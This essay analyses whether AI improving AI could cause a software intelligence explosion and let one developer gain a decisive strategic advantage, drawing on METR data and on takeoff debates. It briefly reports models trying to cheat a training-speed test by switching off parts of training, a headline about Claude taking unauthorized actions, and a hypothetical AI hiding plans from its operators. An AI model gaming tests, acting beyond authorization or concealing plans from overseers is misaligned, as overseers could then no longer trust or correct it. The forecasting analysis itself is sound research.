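AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If the number of chips is fixed, 900 times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments. This is the most important objection to a software explosion, and whether it succeeds depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting.

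Forethought's model combines the two like this:

R = L^a · C^(1−a)

R is research output, L is labor, C is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labor. If a is one-half, multiplying labor by 900 multiplies research output by 30, since 30 is the square root of 900. Extra labor always helps in this formula, however few chips there are. A more general version allows for shortages:

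R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace computing power. The first formula is the special case where σ equals 1. Labor again has a weight of one-half in the table.

| σ | Output with 900 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 times | no limit |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
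| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |

If the value is 0.5, research on the same chips can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are, so the explosion ends almost as soon as it begins. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1 and call this an important assumption.

The economic data are inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could readily replace computing power. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, the two became complements, so a shortage of one would make the other much less useful.

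Surveys of AI researchers are also inconsistent. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses would reduce output equally, the simple formula gives labor a weight of about 0.41, and the agents raise research output by about 23%. But researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only 40%, which implies a weight of about 0.78. A 900-fold increase in labor would raise output 16-fold with the first weight and about 200-fold with the second.

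A deeper problem with both surveys is that they covered conditions fairly close to the present, where labor and computing power are roughly in balance. A σ below 1 might have little visible effect under those conditions but still be decisive once labor had grown 900-fold.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland suggest a thought experiment, cited by Davidson and Houlden, in which a leading company has one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth the speed. If progress would almost stop, adding labor might speed it up a lot. But the effects of cutting and adding labor need not be symmetrical. With σ at 0.5, cutting labor 900-fold would slow research about 450-fold, while increasing it 900-fold would not quite double the speed of research. People who disagree about how much extra labor would help can therefore still agree that the company with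 fewer, slower researchers would make little progress.

A better reply is that abundant AI labor could learn more from the same amount of computing power. AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Better training methods also let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. This helps less if the useful experiments are the largest ones, because those grow as the models do. I can't conclude much from the formula without knowing which kind of experiment matters most, and companies keep that kind of detail secret.

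### Harder ideas, training time and human work

Critics often object that ideas get harder to find. The formula for r already includes this, since every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. It leaves out a related problem, which is that researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with an extra exponent, p:

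length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Doubling the workforce makes research 2^p times as fast, so p = 1 gives the earlier formula. If p were 0.3 and r were 1.2, each doubling would take 97% as long as the previous one, and the whole infinite series would take about 29 times as long as the first doubling, instead of nine times as long with p = 1. Progress would still accelerate, but slowly enough to give people much more time to react.

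Training time is another obstacle. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, help at once, but others help only after the developer trains a new model. Microsoft's latest pretraining run took 38 days, and a doubling can't take only a few days if it needs a run that long. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training can also be faster training, since a method that halves the computing power needed for a model lets the same chips finish it in half the time. But a developer can't use the same gain both to shorten training and to build a better model. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off, their broad conclusions held.

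The loop also slows down if any of the work still needs people. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research speeds up 5.3-fold, and even if AI does that 90% instantly, research speeds up only tenfold, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Researchers can concentrate on the work AI cannot do, but the models of an explosion assume that no such work remains.

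In late 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks of two to four hours, although their success rate had doubled since March. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

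AI seems weakest at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Even work that passes automatic checks may need human review. An entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

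Forecasts of when AI research will no longer need people differ by years. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

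### What Anthropic's faster progress shows

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring the feedback loop. The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

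METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If computing power supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still adds the same amount each year, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double.

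Employees reported much bigger effects. In informal polls, some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers this very weak evidence. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) made a more careful estimate based on the code merged by Anthropic's staff, who were merging eight times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half of their work, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

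A company can easily speed up less than its researchers do. Chip shortages, slow training runs, or researchers overestimating their own gains would each produce such a gap. The difference between 2.8 and 2 is too small, and both figures are too uncertain, to show which is happening.

The doubling is weak evidence about r. It shows that AI has made research more productive, which bears on the initial speed-up in Forethought's model. What happens after that depends on r, but r assumes a fixed number of chips, and Anthropic's supply was growing. Progress can also accelerate for a while when r is below 1, because AI takes over a larger share of the work each month, until there is nothing left to automate.

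To estimate r, researchers would need to track software efficiency and total research effort, including work done by AI, through several doublings. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but outsiders can't see most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding is some evidence against an imminent shortage of chips for experiments, but it does not show that r is above 1.

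### What time horizons show

METR's time horizons are also growing quickly. The original estimate was that they doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

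The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

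A constant doubling time is not evidence that r = 1, even though it looks like that row in the earlier table. A time horizon doesn't measure software efficiency, and nobody knows how much the software has to improve to double it. Going from 20 hours to 40 might take far less improvement than going from one minute to two, or far more. Chips and spending were also growing, so the trend doesn't reflect better software alone.

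The drop in doubling time from seven months to about three and a half is not clear evidence of the loop either. The faster trend appeared in 2025, when AI was doing less of the research than it does now. *METR Time Horizons* also suggests that the trend may reflect the choice of tasks, because METR measured coding, which developers work especially hard to improve.

AI appears to be improving more slowly at real research than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The loop of AI improving AI depends on this messier kind of work, so the benchmark trend probably overstates how close the loop is to running without people.

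### A test on one small training problem

METR has also tested whether AI can improve AI software more cheaply than people can. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

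The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the human is. METR counts the costs of labor, running the AI and chips for experiments in dollars, so the measure covers the resources that the economic models have to combine.

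METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed on the speedrun. It gave several models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimized version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, compared with METR's estimate of about $250,000 for the total human effort. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but called most of them adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

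The test is strong evidence that these models could not have run the loop alone, but it did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured AI working without people, while Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people.

The speedrun could provide an estimate of r for this small problem, which the expenditure horizon does not. The task and the hardware stay fixed, and the 33-fold gain in speed amounts to about five doublings. If each doubling had taken twice as much human effort as the one before, r would be 1, and it would be higher if the effort had grown more slowly. METR's figure of 16 hours per 1% is an average over the whole contest, so it does not show whether the later gains took more effort than the early ones.

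## When a head start grows and when rivals catch up

If AI research speeds up for everyone, a company that is three months ahead can stay three months ahead and still end up with a far better model than its rivals. Whether its lead also grows beyond three months depends on how quickly rivals can copy what it knows.

### What a fixed lead is worth

When capability doubles at a steady rate, a lead in months converts directly into a ratio:

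leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons is about 3.6 months. The table compares this with a pace twice as fast.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the lengths of the tasks that the leader's and the rival's models can complete, so faster progress widens the gap much more for long leads than for short ones. With a tenfold ratio, the leader's model completes two-week projects (ten working days) as reliably as the rival's completes one-day projects.

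*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro lags the leaders by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo by 177 days. If the same lags applied to time horizons, the leaders' horizons would be about 1.8 times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's and 3.1 times as long as Ergo's. If horizons doubled twice as often and the lags stayed the same, the ratios would be about 3.2 and 9.4.

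If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, the ratio keeps growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with a formula for economic output, but the mathematics is the same for capability:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts at 100 and the rival at 90, with time in months and k at 0.001. After nine months, the leader is at 1,000 and the rival at 474. After 9.9 months, the leader is at 10,000 and the rival at 826. The rival stays about 1.1 months behind, but the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's grows from 1.1 to 12. The formula gives the leader an infinite level at ten months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

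### Adding imitation

A rival can also learn from the leader. In a simple model, L is the number of useful ideas the leader has and F is the number the follower has. Each company's ideas grow at a rate g per month, because ideas help it find more ideas. The follower also closes a share c of the gap each month by copying:

dL/dt = gL and dF/dt = gF + c(L − F)

d(L − F)/dt = (g − c)(L − F)

The second line is the first equation minus the other. The gap grows only if g is larger than c, meaning the leader's self-acceleration outpaces the follower's copying. The equations are an illustration, not an estimate of how AI companies behave.

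In the table, the leader starts with 100 ideas and the follower with 50. Ideas grow at a continuously compounded rate g of 20% a month, so they double about every three and a half months, and the follower starts that far behind. After a year, the leader has about 1,100 ideas.

| Share of the gap copied each month (c) | Gap after a year | Lead in time after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 551 ideas | 3.5 months |
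| 10% | 166 ideas | 25 days |
| 20% | 50 ideas | 7 days |
| 30% | 15 ideas | 2 days |

Any copying shortens the lead in time, but the gap in ideas can still grow. With c at 10%, the gap in ideas more than triples while the lead in time falls by about three-quarters. People can therefore disagree about whether a lead is growing, depending on whether they measure it in months or in ideas.

The model's main weakness is that it holds g and c constant. Automated research would raise g. If copying continued at a human pace, g would eventually overtake c, and a gap that had been shrinking for years would start to grow. But a follower could use its own AI to copy faster, which would raise c.

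### An explosion that ends before the rival's begins

A growing gap is not necessarily decisive. That depends mainly on whether the leader's explosion is over, or nearly over, before the follower's begins. If it is, the leader might have the best software its chips can run while the follower's research is still moving at roughly today's pace.

Whether that happens depends on r, the returns to software research. The table assumes that the leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and that the follower starts the same process later, without copying. The table gives the leader's efficiency relative to the follower's when the follower starts.

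| Lead | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 6 times | 8 times | 11 times | 68 times |
| 6 months | 21 times | 64 times | 590 times | at the ceiling |
| 12 months | 110 times | 4,100 times | at the ceiling | at the ceiling |

"At the ceiling" means that the formula gives infinite efficiency, so the leader would have reached whatever limit exists. A one-month lead gives only a twofold advantage in efficiency, whatever r is. With a six-month lead, r determines whether the leader has a large advantage or has already reached the ceiling.

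The length of the first doubling matters as much as the lead. If the first doubling took a week instead of a month, a six-week lead would have the same effect as the six-month lead in the table. The leading companies have usually been weeks or a few months apart, so a short enough first doubling could make even their present gaps decisive.

The advantage would also be temporary. If the follower went through the same explosion, it would reach the same ceiling, delayed by the length of the original lead. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use that time to gain something lasting, such as control of resources or a way to stop the follower.

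### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether one AI project could pull away from all the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

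The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that improved one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

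Yudkowsky replied that two takeovers had already succeeded, apparently meaning the origin of life and the rise of human brains, and asked what made Engelbart's case different. Hanson thought the difference was mostly how easily information spreads. Farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and losers than the origin of life did, because competitors could copy them.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Several of them apply to AI companies in 2026.

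| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Larger | The top three can all run large experiments, while Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips |
| Earlier wins help with later ones | Larger | Models do a growing share of the research on their successors |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger | Much progress still comes from many small improvements |
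| Leaked information | Smaller | Researchers change jobs and rumors spread, but companies hide their models' reasoning |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Most language models use similar designs |

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this, together with the advantage from earlier wins, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant and saw no reason why AI systems would gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools. In terms of the imitation model, Yudkowsky expected g to become very large, while Hanson expected c to keep up.

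The record since then mostly favors Hanson. A large community produced modern AI, and no company has stayed far ahead for long. But the case for Yudkowsky is stronger than it was in 2008. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress suggests that recursivity already has a measurable effect, on a scale that Engelbart's tools never reached.

Yudkowsky also mentioned that binding agreements between competitors could reduce inequality. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such a promise limits a lead only if the leading company keeps it.

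### Christiano's argument from slightly weaker systems

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate with a 2018 essay. Hanson had expected the first powerful AIs to be copies of human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning improved. Christiano's argument did not depend on AIs being brain copies.

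Christiano reasoned that before developers build any extremely capable AI, they will build a slightly worse version that already has almost as large an effect on the world. By the time the stronger system arrives, many companies and governments will be using systems nearly as good, so its owner will have only a small advantage. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. World output doubles over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

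In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems come first but denied that their effects must be almost as large. AlphaGo used mostly existing techniques, yet its playing strength was far above the trend. Yudkowsky also asked where one could find an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Small differences can also matter a lot when success is all or nothing. An AI that can hide only 95% of a plan from its operators has a reason not to act until it can hide all of it.

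They disagreed most about Soares's main example, the rise of humans, whose brains are built much like those of chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas AI developers deliberately work on usefulness, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that this gives no positive reason to expect smooth improvement. The human case shows that a small change in design can unlock many abilities at once, and that could happen to an AI developer too.

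Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that was exceptionally good at hacking, offers some evidence for both views. Rivals came close to it within weeks or months, as Christiano would expect. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 never took full control of the browser in a test where the best models did so about half the time. A model that is modestly behind in general ability can do far worse on a task that requires a minimum level of skill.

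Christiano's argument also assumes that the slightly weaker systems spread. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some employees think their companies' newest models may never be safe enough to release. If the best systems stay inside two or three companies, those companies might still keep one another in check, but everyone else would have less chance to adapt.

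### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The argument has three steps.

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive.
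2. If the AI transition resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months would be equally decisive.
3. A company could build such a lead without being more inventive than the rest of the world combined. It would use everyone's public discoveries but keep its own secret.

Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual. Leaks would not speed up along with research, because humans would still be doing the leaking. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own.

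Other projects could unite against the leader, though Kokotajlo argued that sharing research is harder than agreeing on a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. In 2026 the leaders themselves formed a limited coalition. *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, an iPress article relaying a Bloomberg report, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanging information on how to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models.

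Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the third step and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The original argument had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 ideas a year, a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas and a three-year lead is 300. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead becomes decisive, but it now requires 3,000 ideas. A company that began with 300 secret ideas would then be less than four months ahead.

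Kokotajlo compares competing AI companies to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research, which helps every company.

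In the repaired argument, a leader can keep a decisive lead only if it makes a large share of the discoveries itself. The company in the numerical example needs another 2,700 secret ideas. The table shows how long the company would take to find them if it kept all its discoveries secret and its rivals kept none of theirs secret.

| Leader's share of all discoveries | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
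|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 60% | 4.5 years | 5.4 months |

Kokotajlo still thought that one company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. In this example, the company gets that advantage only if research becomes close to 100 times as fast. The example leaves out the leader's own acceleration, which would help it, and the chance that rivals rediscover its ideas, which would hurt it.

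In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their own innovations secret while using public research. They have partly done so, for example by hiding their models' reasoning. This secrecy slows the spread of ideas that helps every company advance. Letting AI do more of the research could slow it further, because what a company's own agents discover never has to leave the company.

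### Whether copying speeds up too

The corrected argument depends on how fast rivals can copy during a takeoff. Kokotajlo discussed this with Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, in the August 2025 comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that if one country's AI made progress 100 times as fast, other countries would still need months to take apart its products and learn how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He added that human spies would have less to steal, because few people would know the important secrets.

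Davidson asked why designing something new should speed up more than copying, which starts with additional clues. He had been imagining a follower with AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had been imagining one with only people. They agreed that copying could speed up almost as much as research if the follower had such AI, but not if it had only people.

A follower with good but older AI is a harder case. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software explosion, like the one in *AI 2027*, a follower six months behind could have a millionth of the leader's effective computing power, which combines the number of chips with the quality of the software. That gap might be equivalent to the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. The follower's c would rise, but far less than the leader's g. In a slower takeoff, six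 months would matter much less.

They also disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson pointed out that once the software explosion ended, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's and might have years to catch up in building robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the leader's industry to start growing explosively before the software explosion ended, which would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But he conceded that a small country with 5% of the world's computing power would not hold a six-month lead over the United States for long, because the US's larger stock of chips would let it catch up.

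### Using the leader's model to catch up

Parker Whitfill, who coauthored the study of chip bottlenecks, raised a different objection. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps build GPT-7, which helps build GPT-8, the best AI researcher in the world. If OpenAI sells access to GPT-8, a rival could use it to build GPT-9 without paying for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI would then lose much of the advantage of having built GPT-8.

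The fast follower can benefit from GPT-8 without distillation, which would mean training on its answers. It can pay to use GPT-8 to write code, design experiments and find errors. But it doesn't get the model's parameters or the methods that produced it. It still has to pretrain its own model on its own chips, and OpenAI can use GPT-8 for the same work. Access alone would therefore help the follower narrow the gap but not overtake OpenAI, unless it had more chips or used GPT-8 better.

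The leader can keep its best models to itself, sell weaker models, limit how much customers use them, or sell only products that its AI has made. If a company builds a new model every four months and keeps each one private for three, its rivals can use the latest model for only one month in four and have to use the previous generation for the other three.

Companies already do some of this. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes how companies now release their most capable models first to selected users and only later, if at all, to the public. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Restrictions on AI research are the most direct answer to Whitfill, because they let a company sell its model for most purposes without selling the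 ability to build a competitor. Their effectiveness depends on whether they can distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which is often very similar.

Companies have commercial reasons for these limits as well as safety reasons. iPress quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who attributes the limits to scarce computing power, economics, competition and safety. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay from Big Technology, argues that a company has the strongest reason to withhold its model when its lead is narrow. A company far ahead can sell its model at a high price, and companies that are level have little advantage to protect. A company slightly ahead may earn more by using its model to build products that competitors can't yet match.

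However, Big Technology expects withholding models to eliminate much of the income from selling access, which helps pay for chips. A company that earned less could end up with fewer chips than its rivals and lose the lead it was trying to protect. OpenAI's Sam Altman has rejected the idea of withholding models and says he wants everyone to have the technology.

Two Anthropic policies from late 2026 could affect the advantage of secret models in opposite ways. One reduces it by making the company wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two weeks of progress amounts to about 9%, and the actual loss is probably smaller because the company can keep using its older models. The other policy, a pause on the general release of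 new frontier models, increases the advantage by keeping those models from rivals for longer.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a much stronger rule, under which no company could use a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel argues for the rule mainly on safety grounds, but it would also give fast followers access to the leader's best model before the leader could use it to build the next one. Rivals would gain much less if the public version refused to help with AI research.

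A private model can still be stolen. A thief who copied its parameters could run it without safeguards and without paying for its training. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to better protect its models' parameters. Even perfect security would do little against a rival that already has an equally good model. Secrecy is therefore more likely to widen the gap between the leading companies and those that depend on renting their models than to help one leader pull ahead of the others.

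## What a developer far ahead could do, and what would limit it

If one developer's AI did improve faster than rivals could copy it, the developer would have excellent software running in a few data centers, but it would still be far from ruling anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world. He separately considered whether the leader would use that advantage to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship, a democracy or an AI.

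Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks. A developer might therefore be able to do enormous damage long before it could rule.

### From better software to power

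Getting from a software lead to dominance takes three steps, and each needs more than intelligence.

The first step is far better software, which requires chips and electricity and gives the developer a huge staff of artificial researchers. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Anthropic's chief executive compared such a system to a country of ten million people who are all Nobel Prize winners in any field. He expected it to speed up science and economic growth, and to help with intelligence analysis and the control of drone swarms.

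The second step is better technology. To turn ideas into working designs, the AI researchers need laboratories, materials and experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, but that some fields would speed up much more than others. Researchers can make progress in mathematics and computer science by reasoning or simulation, while particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments. If building and testing prototypes takes 18 months of a two-year weapons project, instant thinking would shorten the project by only six months.

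The third step is economic or military power, which requires factories, raw materials, energy, and people or robots to do the work. For example, a company that produces $50 billion worth of goods and services a year would have to grow 2,000-fold, or double about 11 times, to match a world economy of $100 trillion. This would take about 11 years if its industry doubled every year, or 11 months if it doubled every month. How fast robots and factories can multiply therefore matters as much as how clever the AI is.

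The country with the best AI might not be the best at this last step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the United States was far ahead in chips, and therefore ahead in models, but that China was most likely to dominate in applications. China was already better at most kinds of advanced manufacturing. The essay described China's strategy as accepting AI that was a year or two behind and using it in robots, drones and missile targeting, while better American models were used to answer questions from data centers.

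A developer might not have to outproduce the world, though. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began the conquest of an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by local allies and by diseases the inhabitants had no immunity to. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking of any shortcut to power what materials it needs, who could use it, how long they would need to control the AI, and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee might control the AI for just a few hours, which would leave time for only the fastest shortcuts. The shortcuts that need the least equipment seem better suited to causing damage than to governing afterwards.

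### Why a software explosion would concentrate power

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and tools. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run more factories.

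Forethought expects the loops to start in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and developers can generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialized knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Building factories requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. The earlier loops would keep running after the later ones began, so the figures in the table are cumulative. Effective computing power again counts both chips and software.

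| Loops running | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing power | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 75% | 10^18-fold | The same owners, with indirect influence from chip suppliers |
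| All three | Years to build new chip factories | 90% | 10^23-fold | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry |

Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation or war. Adding factories makes acceleration more likely because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, as long as there are enough raw materials.

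A software explosion would concentrate power because the leader could continue with the chips it already had, even if Taiwan stopped exporting chips on the day the explosion began. Forethought thinks that power could end up in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, where most AI chips and frontier developers are. Developers rent many of their chips, so data center owners could cut them off. But a handful of American companies own most of those data centers, so this would not spread power very far.

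The slower loops need much more cooperation. TSMC could refuse to manufacture a new design, or offer it to a rival on the same terms, and the Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting its machines. South Korea and Japan also supply essential parts of the industry. Expanding chip production would also require mines, power plants and construction companies. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to matter more at that stage, because they can expand their industry quickly and have fewer rules restricting it.

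How concentrated power becomes therefore depends on how much software can improve before the leader needs anyone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and further progress depends on new chips and factories. Rivals could catch up while those are being built. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI speeds up chip design and construction so much that progress never noticeably slows. Suppliers would then have less bargaining power, since the leader could offer them technology that nobody else had.

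### The case for a decisive military advantage

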